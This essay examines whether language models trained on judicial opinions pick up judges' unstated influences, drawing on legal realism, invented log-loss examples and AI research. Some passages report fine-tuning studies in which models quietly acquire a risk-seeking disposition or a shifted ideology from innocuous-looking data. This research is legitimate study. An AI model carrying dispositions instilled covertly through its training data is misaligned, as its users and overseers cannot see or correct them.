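# Whether language models absorb extra-legal decision factors from legal texts

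## What legal realists said decides cases, and how a model learns from legal text

Legal realism is a view of judging that American lawyers, judges and law professors developed in the 1920s and 1930s. The realists held that legal rules and the reasons judges give in their opinions do not by themselves explain how cases come out. They thought judges also respond to a sense of fairness, the type of situation in front of them and their views on policy, and seldom write these things down. Large language models learn from collections of text that include judicial opinions, lawyers' briefs and scholarly commentary. A model might pick up the unwritten influences from their effects on these texts, or it might learn only the official account, in which outcomes follow from the rules and stated reasons. Its leanings might instead come from other text, such as newspapers and novels, or from the later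 training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### A case the rule did not settle

In 1884 George Krementz patented a collar button whose hollow head, stem and base were formed from one continuous piece of sheet metal. He later sued the S. Cottle Company over it. In June 1889 the judge in *Krementz v. Cottle Co* (Circuit Court, S.D. New York) held the patent void for lack of novelty, relying on two patents from 1876. Robert Stokes had patented a one-piece metal button that, in the judge's view, differed from Krementz's only in having a flat, solid head. John Keats had patented a one-piece button with a hollow head and stem of the same form as Krementz's. Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court considered the same two patents in *Krementz v. S. Cottle Company* and found that Krementz's button was a patentable invention that neither man had anticipated. The vote was 8–0, according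 to Ballotpedia's *Krementz v. The S. Cottle Company*.

The justices had to decide whether the button showed invention or only the ordinary skill of a mechanic, and they conceded that this line is not easy to draw. Hutcheson (1929), in *The Judgment Intuitive*, quotes a treatise writer named Roberts, who found the logic of their conclusion baffling and called it "a confession of doubt" and a guess. He thought that judges in such cases decided what seemed just and fair in the circumstances.

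A model trained on the opinion would be exposed to the test, the result, and a description of the earlier patents that fits the result rather well. The trial judge had seen a button with a different head, but the U.S. Supreme Court saw a fastening stud with a rivet-like head, built to resist strain and evidently never designed for a collar. If Roberts was right about what moved the justices, a model would have to infer it from similar choices across many opinions or learn it from a book like his.

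### The realist texts

Joseph Hutcheson had been a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years when he wrote his essay. Roberts wanted courts to replace their guesses about invention with objective criteria. Hutcheson answered that no such criteria are reliable in close patent cases, and that good judges feel their way to a decision and are right to do so. By his own account, he decided plain cases more or less offhand. In difficult cases, he went through all the material, thought about it, and waited for a hunch, the flash of understanding that connects the question to an answer. He wrote the opinion afterwards to justify the hunch.

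Hutcheson gave an example from his own court. The lawyers in a patent suit disagreed about whether a device was an invention of the highest order or a mechanical improvement, and he told them from the bench that he would wait for his mind to "hunch it out." After the hunch came, he found invention and infringement and wrote an opinion in orthodox legal reasoning that both sides accepted. One lawyer had openly welcomed the hunch, but it was the reasoning that satisfied the other, who had listened impatiently.

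In Hutcheson's account, judges cannot simply do as they please. A judge must find a legal category that at least plausibly supports the result, and since law grows in small steps, the category can never be wholly new. Hutcheson also wrote that once the case is over, the path to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view." This means that some judges could not report what moved them even if they wanted to, and he did not accuse judges of hiding their real reasons.

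Herman Oliphant had published "A Return to Stare Decisis" the year before (*stare decisis* is the practice of following precedent). He claimed that judges react much more to the particular facts of the dispute they are hearing than to the broad abstractions in opinions and treatises. *Rethinking Legal Realism* (Leiter, 1997) recounts his evidence, which came from a set of conflicting decisions on promises not to compete. Oliphant sorted them by who had made the promise. The promises that courts refused to enforce all came from employees who had agreed not to compete with their employer after leaving, while those that courts enforced all came from sellers of a business who had agreed not to compete with the buyer. Guild regulations of the time, which the opinions did not mention, explained the rulings for employees, and the economics of selling a business explained the others.

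Karl Llewellyn, a Columbia professor and the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business dealings, argued that precedent left judges so much room because lawyers accept more than one way of reading an earlier case. A court may take the case to stand only for what was strictly necessary to the judgment, or for the whole rule on which the earlier judges chose to rest it. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, Llewellyn (1950) reported that a good state court had handled its own earlier cases in 26 different ways in a single day's opinions, and he regarded all 26 as correct. He found the same freedom in statutes, and printed the accepted canons of interpretation in opposing pairs. For example, one canon says that a statute cannot go beyond its text, while its opposite lets a court carry the statute beyond its text to achieve its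 purpose. A disputed point of law might therefore have two, three or ten correct answers, and judges must choose among them on some other basis. Llewellyn pointed to the tradition of the court and the temper of its members, but above all to their sense of the situation. In about six appeals out of ten, he thought, the judges feel that sense so clearly that they can fit the authorities to it with almost no effort.

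Leiter, a philosopher of law, later reduced these writings to a "Core Claim" that judges respond primarily to the stimulus of facts. The word "primarily" matters because hardly any realist thought that rules never count. Leiter also wanted to correct a popular picture of realism in which judges follow personal whim and rationalize their decisions afterwards. He traced that picture to Jerome Frank, who put the individual judge's personality at the centre. On Leiter's reading, most of the others thought that lawyers can predict how judges will react to a given set of facts, because judges share a professional training and a familiarity with ordinary business, and so react in largely the same way. A reaction that hundreds of judges share will show up as a regularity across thousands of opinions, while one judge's quirks may leave a language model almost nothing to learn from.

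### Fairness, situation types and policy

An extra-legal factor is anything that influences a legal decision even though the law gives it no weight. One example is a *fairness intuition*, a judge's sense that an outcome would be right or wrong on the facts. Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. Woerner, a St. Louis lawyer who wrote about such cases, observed that the statute made no exception for murderers. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), Judge Landon concluded that the law allowed Palmer to inherit. In 1889, over two dissents, New York's highest court reversed, reasoning that lawmakers could never have intended a murderer to benefit. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* presents the case as a classic conflict between the letter and the spirit of the law. A realist would suspect that the judges first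 found the result intolerable and then looked for an intention that would prevent it.

Sympathy for one party also belongs under this heading, though Llewellyn distrusted it. He called such sympathies "fireside" equities and warned that a court that gives in to them will find an excuse to favor one litigant and set a bad rule for later cases.

A *situation type* is a recurring pattern of facts that judges treat alike, whatever doctrine they cite. Max Radin, another realist, thought that judges learn a set of standard transactions from their experience as citizens and lawyers, and that matching a case to one of these early on steers their decision. Leiter retells an example from Llewellyn. New York courts had a rule that a buyer who rejects a shipment and formally states some objections gives up any others. In a number of cases the rule looked harsh, because the buyer might not have known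 of the other defects, or the seller could not have repaired them anyway. Llewellyn looked at the facts and found that in each of these cases the market price had fallen and the buyer wanted to get out of the contract. The judges were using the rule about objections to hold buyers to their bargains.

A *policy leaning* is a view about what the law should achieve in society at large. Llewellyn's example was the labor injunction, a court order against a strike or similar action by workers. American courts between 1880 and 1910 professed strict loyalty to precedent, but they greatly expanded precedent to issue these orders because they saw a desperate need. Political scientists later built a theory around policy leanings, called the "attitudinal model." According to *Law and Behavior* (2014), the model treats ideology as the most important determinant of judicial behaviour, ahead of law, and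 the realists were among its forerunners.

The factors overlap. Llewellyn classified the labor injunction under the sense of the situation, and a judge who holds a buyer to a bad bargain may well think the ruling both fair and good for trade.

### Why the line between legal and extra-legal is disputed

Leiter counts statutes, precedents and deductions from them as legal reasons, and the unfairness of penalising a particular defendant as a nonlegal one. He admits that the dispute between realists and their opponents presupposes some way of telling the two apart. A judge's attention to the facts isn't enough to show that the reasons were nonlegal, because every rule makes some facts relevant and applying the rule means attending to them. The distinction is hard to apply to the murdered grandfather in *Riggs*. The judges applied the law if it already contained a principle against profiting from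 one's own crime, but went outside it if the law on wills consists only of the statute's words.

Even Rohan (1963), a sympathetic reader of Llewellyn, had trouble separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. His article *The Common Law Tradition*, on Llewellyn's book of the same name, agreed that it should make no difference that a plaintiff is a widow and the defendant a railroad. But he disagreed with Llewellyn about *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case about a car wheel. Buick had bought eighty thousand wheels from one maker, and none had proved to contain defective wood. Llewellyn treated this as a fireside equity in Buick's favour. Rohan thought a manufacturer's safety record could hardly be irrelevant, and he suggested that facts lie along a range from clearly relevant to clearly irrelevant.

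Extra-legal factors can also become law. Oliphant had to sort cases by their facts to see that employees and sellers of businesses fared differently. *When the Deal Closes, the Trade Secrets Don't* (National Law Review, 2026) now states that courts are generally more receptive to a covenant tied to the sale of a business, where the buyer is paying for goodwill, than to one imposed as a condition of employment. Llewellyn wrote another such factor, trade custom, into Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The article requires good faith, which includes "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade," so a judge who enforces the customs of a trade is now applying the Code. If a model treats employees and sellers differently today, that is therefore not evidence of hidden influences, because the difference may only reflect current doctrine.

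Scholars also disagree, more deeply, about what the realists proved. Formalism, as Leiter defines it in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (2010), includes the claim that legitimate legal reasons justify only one outcome, at least in a range of cases. A formalist decision follows rule and precedent and ignores extra-legal factors. Most realists denied that legal reasons are enough to justify only one outcome in the doubtful cases that reach appeal. Etchemendy, in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (2021), accepts their evidence but thinks it supports less than they supposed. Lawyers can build equally good arguments for opposite results, which shows that people with normal training and resources often cannot find the right answer, but not that no right answer exists. On this view, calling a factor extra-legal describes what moved the judge and leaves open whether the law had an answer.

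### How a model learns from legal text

In *pretraining*, one stage of building a language model, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of one). The training program checks which piece came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this piece would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right piece. If the next word is "reversed", the penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave it 50 percent and about 0.11 if it gave it 90 percent. The program repeats this over trillions of pieces. Nothing in this process separates reasons that moved a judge from reasons the judge added later. Anything that helps predict the next word can leave a trace in the model, and the argument that hidden factors pass from judges to models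 rests on this possibility.

*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as one court's decisions or a collection of legal questions with good answers. *Post-training* is everything done after pretraining to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on sample conversations and usually training on ratings, in which people or other models score answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that scores well. If raters prefer even-handed, rule-abiding answers, this training may suppress a leaning the model learned from its legal corpus, or give it a new one.

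A legal corpus is the body of opinions, briefs, statutes and commentary that a model learns from. An opinion combines the court's version of the facts with a rule, reasons and a result. Published opinions come disproportionately from appeals, where the law was uncertain enough to dispute. In a dissent, another judge reaches a different conclusion from the same facts. Llewellyn advised anyone who wanted to know a court's current habits to read its latest volume of reports from start to finish.

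Briefs appeal to fairness more openly than opinions do. When Leiter wrote his first brief, an older litigator told him that the facts section wins or loses the case. The litigator said that the judge should finish that section feeling that the client has been wronged, and that the law section merely gives the judge "a place to hang his hat." A model can learn from briefs what lawyers think will move a judge, but briefs don't record who won, so it needs the matching opinions to learn whether the arguments worked. Statutes provide rules with hardly any facts. Commentary is the only part of the corpus where writers regularly name the hidden factors. Hutcheson's essay and Llewellyn's article are freely available online, but so are many textbooks that present judging as the application of rules.

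All of this is a small share of a general-purpose model's pretraining text, which also includes many stories about widows and railroads.

### Knowing a factor and acting on it

A model can use a factor to describe or predict judges' decisions without letting it affect the outcome when asked to decide a case. Suppose a user asks what the New York courts would have done about the buyer who rejected a shipment in a falling market. A model that has absorbed Llewellyn's analysis may answer that the drop in price would have counted heavily against the buyer. If the user then asks the model to decide the case itself under the waiver rule, it may make a formalist decision, applying the rule in the same way whatever the market did.

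Conversely, a model might favour widows over railroads in its decisions while citing only doctrine in its explanations, much as Hutcheson's patent opinion argued for a result he had reached by other means. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of which factors affect its decisions. Researchers can learn more from a counterfactual test, in which they give the model the same case twice with one fact changed and check whether the decision changes. The test works only if the law gives that fact no weight, so every experiment requires researchers to take a position on the disputed line between legal and extra-legal factors.

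This matters for *specification by legal text*, which means setting what an AI system should do by pointing it to statutes, opinions or legal standards. Some proposals to align AI with human values through law depend on it. Suppose a system had been told to follow the decisions Oliphant collected. It could have complied either by trying to apply the conflicting doctrine in the opinions or by following the consistent pattern Oliphant found in the facts.

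## The argument that legal text passes hidden factors to the model

Oliphant found his pattern by sorting decisions according to their facts. A language model receives the same facts in training and, according to one argument, will find such patterns without being instructed to. Judges' decisions depend partly on factors that they omit from their reasons, but these factors leave traces in the facts that the judges recite. In training, a model learns to use whatever helps it predict the next word, and the recited facts usually come before the outcome. The model therefore learns how the unstated factors affect outcomes.

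The argument requires only that a factor, such as remorse or a falling market, leave a trace in the text that correlates with the ruling. The model doesn't have to understand why the factor moves a judge. Llewellyn could find the falling market behind the rejected shipments only because the facts of those cases showed it. If a judge rules against a party because the lawyer was rude, and nobody writes that down, a model can't learn from the text that rudeness affected the ruling.

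The realists supported the claim about unstated factors with case studies, and later researchers have used statistics. Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn (2020), in *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony*, looked for extra-legal factors in 5,453 French divorce decisions. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict whether a court would grant alimony, then ranked the variables by how much the trees relied on them. The court's location should not matter, because the same law applies throughout France, but it ranked first with a score of 107.1, far ahead of the lump sum requested (33.7) and the husband's salary (30.5).

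The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because this way of scoring tends to favour variables with many possible values, and the decisions came from dozens of courts. When Muhlenbach and colleagues removed the location, the model still reached 99.89 percent accuracy. They also cite Medvedeva and others, who predicted trial outcomes fairly well from the judges' surnames alone. That result is harder to explain if only the law matters. Muhlenbach and colleagues expected any model trained on biased rulings to inherit the biases.

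### A worked example

Log loss is the penalty from pretraining, −ln p, averaged over many predictions and measured in nats. Here p is the probability the model gave to what happened, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. If the model gave the actual outcome only 1 percent, the penalty is 4.6 nats. Over many cases, a model gets the lowest average when its probabilities match how often each outcome occurs.

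In an invented example, 1,000 convicted defendants appeal over a mistake at trial. Precedent favours affirming the conviction in every case, and the law gives no weight to remorse. Half of the defendants have shown remorse, and the opinions record it. The judges affirm the convictions of 400 of the 500 unremorseful defendants but only 250 of the 500 remorseful ones.

A model that ignores remorse can do no better than give affirmance a probability of 0.65 every time, since the judges affirmed 650 convictions in all. Its average log loss is

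−(0.65 ln 0.65 + 0.35 ln 0.35) ≈ 0.647 nats.

A model that uses remorse gives affirmance 0.50 for remorseful defendants and 0.80 for the others. Its predictions cost 0.693 nats on average in the remorseful cases and 0.500 in the rest, so its overall average is

(0.693 + 0.500) / 2 ≈ 0.597 nats.

Taking remorse into account lowers the average loss by about 0.05 nats per appeal. A model that had learned only the precedent, and assigned affirmance a 99 percent probability in every appeal, would have an average loss of about 1.62 nats. Training would push that model to lower the probability to 65 percent, and then to distinguish the remorseful defendants from the others.

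### Where in the opinion the factor acts

A model predicts an opinion one piece at a time, and an opinion in the traditional order recites the facts, gives the reasons and only then states the outcome. The probability of everything after the facts is a product of two terms:

p(reasons, outcome | facts) = p(reasons | facts) × p(outcome | facts, reasons)

The bar means "given". Suppose that in the invented appeals, judges who affirm read the precedent broadly enough to cover the mistake at hand, and judges who reverse read it narrowly, as confined to its own facts. Llewellyn thought lawyers accept both kinds of reading. By the last line of the opinion, the judge has already adopted one reading, which nearly determines the outcome. A model can then give the right outcome a probability of perhaps 0.99, for a loss of 0.01 nats, whether or not it has learned anything about remorse.

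Remorse matters earlier, when the model has seen the facts and must predict which reading comes next. A narrow reading follows in half of the opinions that mention remorse and in a fifth of the others. Almost all of the 0.05 nats therefore comes from better predictions of the reasons. The model learns to choose doctrine to suit the facts, much as Hutcheson did after his hunch, though each argument it writes can still be orthodox.

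To detect this, researchers need to stop the text after the facts and then ask the model for the outcome. If they also include the court's reasoning, remorse will seem to have no influence.

Many American appellate opinions announce the result in the opening paragraph, so a model can use the result to predict the facts that follow. In the invented appeals, 71 percent of the reversals involve a remorseful defendant, compared with 38 percent of the affirmances, so a model that has already seen "we reverse" can better predict whether the judge will mention remorse. Its prediction loss again falls by 0.05 nats, because remorse and the outcome carry the same amount of information about each other.

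This is tiny compared with everything else the model has to predict. If an opinion runs to 4,000 word pieces with an average loss of 1.5 nats each, the total is 6,000 nats, and remorse accounts for less than a thousandth of one percent of it. A model may learn vocabulary, citation style and a great deal of doctrine before it learns anything about remorse. But training pushes the model in the same direction across all the opinions, and real corpora contain far more than 1,000 of them. The arithmetic establishes the direction of that push but gives little indication of how much a particular model will learn.

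### When the facts are incomplete or slanted

So far, the judges have recorded remorse whenever it was present. If they never record it, the model goes back to predicting 0.65 for everyone, and more training on the same opinions won't help.

The model may still find a substitute. Suppose that 80 percent of the remorseful defendants and 20 percent of the others had repaid their victims, that the opinions record the repayment, and that repayment itself makes no difference to the judges. A model could then recover about a third of the saving by using repayment, and would predict as if repayment mattered to the judges.

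Judges also write up the facts after they have decided, and they may include remorse mainly when it helps justify the result. Suppose they mention it in all 250 reversals that involve a remorseful defendant, but in only 50 of the 250 affirmances. The table compares the four versions of the invented appeals.

| What the judges record | Affirmed where recorded | Affirmed elsewhere | Average log loss |
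|---|---|---|---|
| Remorse, whenever present | 50% | 80% | 0.597 |
| Neither remorse nor repayment | – | 65% | 0.647 |
| Repayment but not remorse | 56% | 74% | 0.629 |
| Remorse, mostly when reversing | 17% | 86% | 0.422 |

The slanted opinions are the easiest to predict, but they lead the model to overestimate the effect of remorse. It learns that judges affirm 86 percent of convictions when the opinion doesn't mention remorse and 17 percent when it does, although remorse itself only lowered the rate from 80 to 50 percent. Slant can even make remorse seem to matter when it has no effect. If the judges had affirmed 65 percent of convictions for remorseful and unremorseful defendants alike, but mentioned remorse just as selectively, they would have affirmed 27 percent of the cases where they mentioned it and 77 percent of the rest. A model would wrongly associate remorse with leniency.

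Real opinions carry this risk. *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) warns that a writer could arrange even a section headed "Case Facts" to favour the result they prefer. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the outcome leaks into the facts. Using 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal decisions, they trained several classifiers to predict whether each claim had won, lost or ended in some other way. The classifiers worked from brief summaries of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome.

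The best classifier whose workings Watson and colleagues could inspect used three-word phrases and scored 62.27 on Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 100. They then had a language model pick out the phrases that gave away the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it flagged 200 of the 5,000. A classifier that used only those 200 still scored 56.07. Doctoral students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 from the same summaries.

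When Watson and colleagues retrained the classifier without the 200 phrases, it scored 61.62, so its performance hardly depended on them. They conclude that a genuine legal signal remains after the giveaway phrases are removed. Some of that signal could be subtler slant that the filter missed. A law professor agreed with the language model's labels on only 53 percent of a sample of 30 phrases. Watson and colleagues also cite an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions got worse when researchers used documents from before the judgment. However, such documents may also lack legally relevant information.

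The traces on which the argument depends are therefore easy to find in recited facts, but some of them come from the writing of the opinion and are not evidence of what influenced the judge. A model has no direct way to distinguish these traces from the others.

### Evidence that models infer what no document states

To absorb a hidden factor, a model has to connect facts and outcomes scattered across many opinions. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) used artificial data to test this ability, which it calls *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. A model with this ability can infer a hidden fact from many training documents, none of which states it, and use the fact later without seeing the documents again.

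In one task they gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between the code-named city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The training data contained no questions about the cities' identities. When the researchers later asked what a code name stood for, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. It also assigned a 57 percent probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

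Their coin task is closer to judging because a coin's bias, like the tendencies of the judges in the invented appeals, shows only over many uncertain results. The researchers trained models to predict single flips of biased coins, then asked them about the bias. A model had to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models seldom gave the correct bias outright. But those trained on an 80 percent coin put more probability on the answer "0.8" than those trained on a 70 percent coin, and the researchers could use this difference to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

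Three other tasks used mathematics. After training on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, GPT-3.5 could define most of them and often compute their inverses, but it struggled with more complicated ones. It put 80 percent probability on the right values of hidden true-or-false variables after seeing only whether sums of them were odd or even. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, it identified the pair more often than chance, but not reliably. On all five tasks, GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that it inferred the hidden facts during training rather than when asked.

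Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that they had built their datasets for the purpose, and that realistic text is more varied and full of irrelevant documents. A coin in their data had a name and only landed heads or tails, while an appeal contains hundreds of facts, with nothing to mark remorse as the relevant one.

Later work extended the finding from facts to dispositions, and a judge's sympathies are dispositions. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the target answer was always the riskier option, keeping "risk" and related words out of the data. Asked for one word on its attitude to risk, the model answered "bold" 54 percent of the time, "aggressive" 23 percent and "reckless" 20 percent. A model trained on the opposite choices always answered "cautious". In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*,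 Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found that 200 answers about economics shifted a model's politics on unrelated topics.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what changes inside a model on tasks like these. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that training often did little more than add a nearly constant set of numbers to the model's internal activity, whatever the text. This pushed the model towards a general concept that they suggest it already had. After training on safe choices, the words closest to the added numbers included "cautious" and "lowering". The effect was also fragile. On the city and function tasks, training one layer produced the inference, but training all layers together produced almost none.

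If legal training works in the same way, a model should absorb sympathy for remorseful defendants more easily than it absorbs Llewellyn's situation types. It already has a concept of remorse from novels and newspapers, but there is no everyday word for a buyer who complains about defects because the market has fallen. The model might learn that concept from legal commentary, such as an essay by Llewellyn, and connect it to instances in thousands of opinions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts stated in earlier training data to make inferences about examples in later data.

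All of these experiments fine-tuned a finished model, whereas most legal text enters during pretraining. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) comes closer to pretraining. Its small networks, of the same general type as language models, learned to predict the next token in artificial data with a known causal structure. They developed internal representations of the variables behind the data and tracked the evidence for a hidden common cause. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases may take place during training, as the model learns to compress the data. The 0.05-nat reduction in log loss on the invented appeals is compression of this kind, since a lower log loss means that the same text fits into a shorter code.

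Evidence from real human decisions is more modest. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgments of texts in seven fields, including law. They trained one model on the texts and another only on scores for criteria that a language model could apply or a program could check. The first model did better in every field, though not on every task. For readers' votes on short stories, it scored 0.792 and the second model scored 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

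In law and journalism, as in mathematics and coding, the criteria recovered at least 85 percent of the full model's improvement over guessing. The legal tasks concerned patent examiners, agencies responding to public comments, and votes on answers to legal questions, and none involved judges deciding cases. The share the criteria missed doesn't measure hidden factors, because a factor can be easy to state as a criterion and still be extra-legal, as "the defendant seems sorry" would be in the invented appeals.

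### Predicting judges and deciding cases

The argument and the experiments support the view that a model can learn extra-legal factors. Learning these factors is different from acting on them, though the difference is very small after pretraining alone. A model at that stage can only continue text, so it decides a case by continuing an opinion. In the invented appeals, it would reverse half of the remorseful defendants' convictions and a fifth of the others, because the judges did. After post-training, an assistant might still predict a 50 percent chance that these judges would affirm a remorseful defendant's conviction, yet affirm every conviction when it decides the appeals itself.

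Even a model that decided cases exactly as it predicted judges would might appear not to use remorse. Suppose the judges had affirmed 55 percent of the remorseful defendants' convictions. A model that always chose the more likely outcome would affirm every conviction, and a counterfactual test of its verdicts would find no effect. Researchers would see the effect only in the probabilities the model assigned to each outcome.

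Accurate prediction is also a poor standard for decisions, because a perfect predictor of these judges would have to reproduce an influence that has no legal weight. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) questions the use of predictions in legal settings, partly because so few systems make them. It cites a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so.

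An experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests how a model could represent other people's leanings without adopting them. After they trained a model to take risks, it also described other people, such as a user's friend Lucy, as rather fond of risk. This spillover almost disappeared when they added training questions about six other people, answered as the original model would have answered them. It almost disappeared even for people who were not in the training data, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. An assistant might likewise keep the judges' sympathy for remorseful defendants separate from its own dispositions. But absorption from legal text would have to run from the judges to the assistant, which is the opposite direction to the spillover in this experiment.

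## The argument that models learn only the official account of judging

Most writing about judges describes them as applying rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) argue that language models learn this description and decide cases accordingly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant had swayed the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran's main explanation is that the model had learned the "official story", in which clear rules settle cases and leave judges little room for choice.

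Judicial opinions present each outcome as the result of rules. Judges describe their work the same way in public, as John Roberts did in 2005 when he compared judges to umpires, who apply the rules but don't make them. Civics teachers pass this account on to children. Scholars and lawyers have a more realist understanding, but Posner and Saran think the junior-high civics version outweighs it in the training text. A model continues a prompt in the way its training text makes most likely, so it should decide cases the way judges claim to. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture, arguing that AI systems learn the formal reasoning in opinions without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it.

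As support, Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o still affirmed the conviction when they told it to take a legal realist approach. It used moral and policy considerations to defend the rule it was applying, whereas a realist judge might have used them to depart from the rule.

The small share of realist writing may matter less than it appears to, because a model's predictions depend on the text in front of it. When that text is the facts of an appeal, thousands of real appeals are a better guide to the next words than a civics textbook. An assistant told to act as a judge would follow the textbook only if it drew more on general descriptions of judging than on opinions. That is possible, especially when the prompt opens by telling the model that it is an appeals judge, as Posner and Saran's did.

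Post-training could also explain the result. Posner and Saran write that their conclusion would not apply to models that developers have fine-tuned or trained on human feedback. But OpenAI had already used both methods to turn GPT-4o into an assistant, so Posner and Saran presumably mean further training aimed at judging.

### The case against fine-tuning on opinions

Posner and Saran considered fine-tuning a model to decide more like the human judges, but gave three reasons for not doing it. The most important was that published opinions would be unlikely to teach a model to consider sympathy, ideology or anything else that judges leave out. They inferred this from their experiment, in which none of the judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. They also doubted that training suited to one unusual war crimes case would carry over to other cases, and thought fine-tuning involved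 too many contestable choices, such as which decisions to include and how to score the results.

They conceded that if fine-tuning did bring a model closer to the judges, the more plausible cause would be "learned statistical associations between the case condition and the judges' decisions."

This largely supports the argument from prediction, which holds that a model will link recited facts to outcomes and doesn't require the model to treat sympathy as a reason. A model that learned from the invented appeals to reverse more often for remorseful defendants would be acting on an extra-legal factor, even if every opinion in its training data gave only doctrinal reasons. Posner and Saran may require more than this before they would say the model considers sympathy, but a counterfactual test could not distinguish considering sympathy from having learned that link.

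Both sides accept that judges' stated reasons omit sympathy. They disagree about whether this silence also removes the trace of sympathy from the facts.

The judges' explanations can't settle that question because they averaged 93 words, which leaves little room for the statement of facts that a published opinion usually has. But the experiment also shows how a trace could go missing. The details that made the defendant sympathetic appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, not in the trial court's judgment. A model that had only the judgment and the judges' votes could not have connected the defendant's remorse with the outcome.

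### Signs that models learn from outcomes

Posner and Saran's results contain a hint that models learn from outcomes as well as from reasons. GPT-4o showed some tendency to affirm even when precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suggest this may reflect its training, since appeals courts affirm in the great majority of cases. Judges do not normally give that statistic as a reason for affirming, so if they are right, the model has learned a pattern that is missing from the official account. It might also have learned the statistic directly, since courts publish it. In his lecture, Posner acknowledged that AI platforms are remarkably good at finding patterns across recurring fact scenarios, and Llewellyn's situation types are patterns of this kind.

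French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate provide more direct evidence that decisions carry such traces. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used a language model to extract structured information from the decisions, then trained conventional machine-learning models to predict 18,937 rulings. Some models learned from a single judge's past rulings, and a general model learned from those of many judges. The best single-judge models scored up to 92.85 percent on F1, a measure of accuracy, while the general model scored 82.63 percent with 20 to 100 times more training examples. The patterns learned from one judge's rulings did not transfer to other judges.

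Zambrano sees this as support for legal realism. If the law and the facts were enough to determine each ruling, knowing which judge had decided it shouldn't help predict it. However, the French Civil Code lists considerations for these cases without saying how to weigh them, so judges who weigh them differently may all be applying the law. A judge who almost always chose the mother would also be easy to predict. Because the information came from the decisions themselves, a single-judge model may also have partly learned how that judge writes up the facts.

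### Cases that settle

Even if opinions contain traces of hidden factors, a legal corpus is a poor sample of disputes. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases that reach judgment differ systematically from those that settle. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out their model. The parties go to trial when

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

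Here P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S their combined cost of settling, and J the damages at stake.

Both sides know the legal standard, but each is slightly wrong about where the case falls in relation to it. Suppose the plaintiff places the case on the line between winning and losing, and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then estimates a 50 percent chance that the plaintiff will win, and the defendant estimates 16 percent. If a trial would cost more than a settlement by 20 percent of the damages, this 34-point gap is enough for them to go to trial. If both sides placed the case two standard deviations lower, the same disagreement about the facts would produce a gap of only about 2 points, and they would settle. Close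 cases therefore go to trial more often than clear ones.

The selection of cases that reach judgment can hide an extra-legal factor. In an invented example, lawyers score the strength of each claim from 0 to 100. Judges find for widows whose claims score at least 40 and for other plaintiffs whose claims score at least 60, and the lawyers know it. Only cases within 10 points of the relevant threshold reach judgment, and their scores are spread evenly across that range. Widows and other plaintiffs then both win half of their decided cases. A model that connected outcomes only with the type of plaintiff would learn nothing about judges' sympathy for widows.

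But a model also has the evidence described in the opinion. The average winning widow has a score of 45, while the average losing plaintiff who is not a widow has a score of 55. Weaker claims succeed when the plaintiff is a widow, and a model could learn this if the opinions described the evidence well enough.

Selection is also weaker than Priest and Klein believed. They inferred from a trial rate of 1 percent that 99 percent of cases settled. But courts resolve many cases on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. Klerman and Lee also cite a study of employment discrimination claims in which plaintiffs won less often during recessions, when workers were expected to bring weaker cases. If selection had been complete, the win rate would have stayed the same. They cite many other studies in which a judge's race, gender or appointing president affected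 outcomes, so extra-legal influences are visible in decided cases despite selection.

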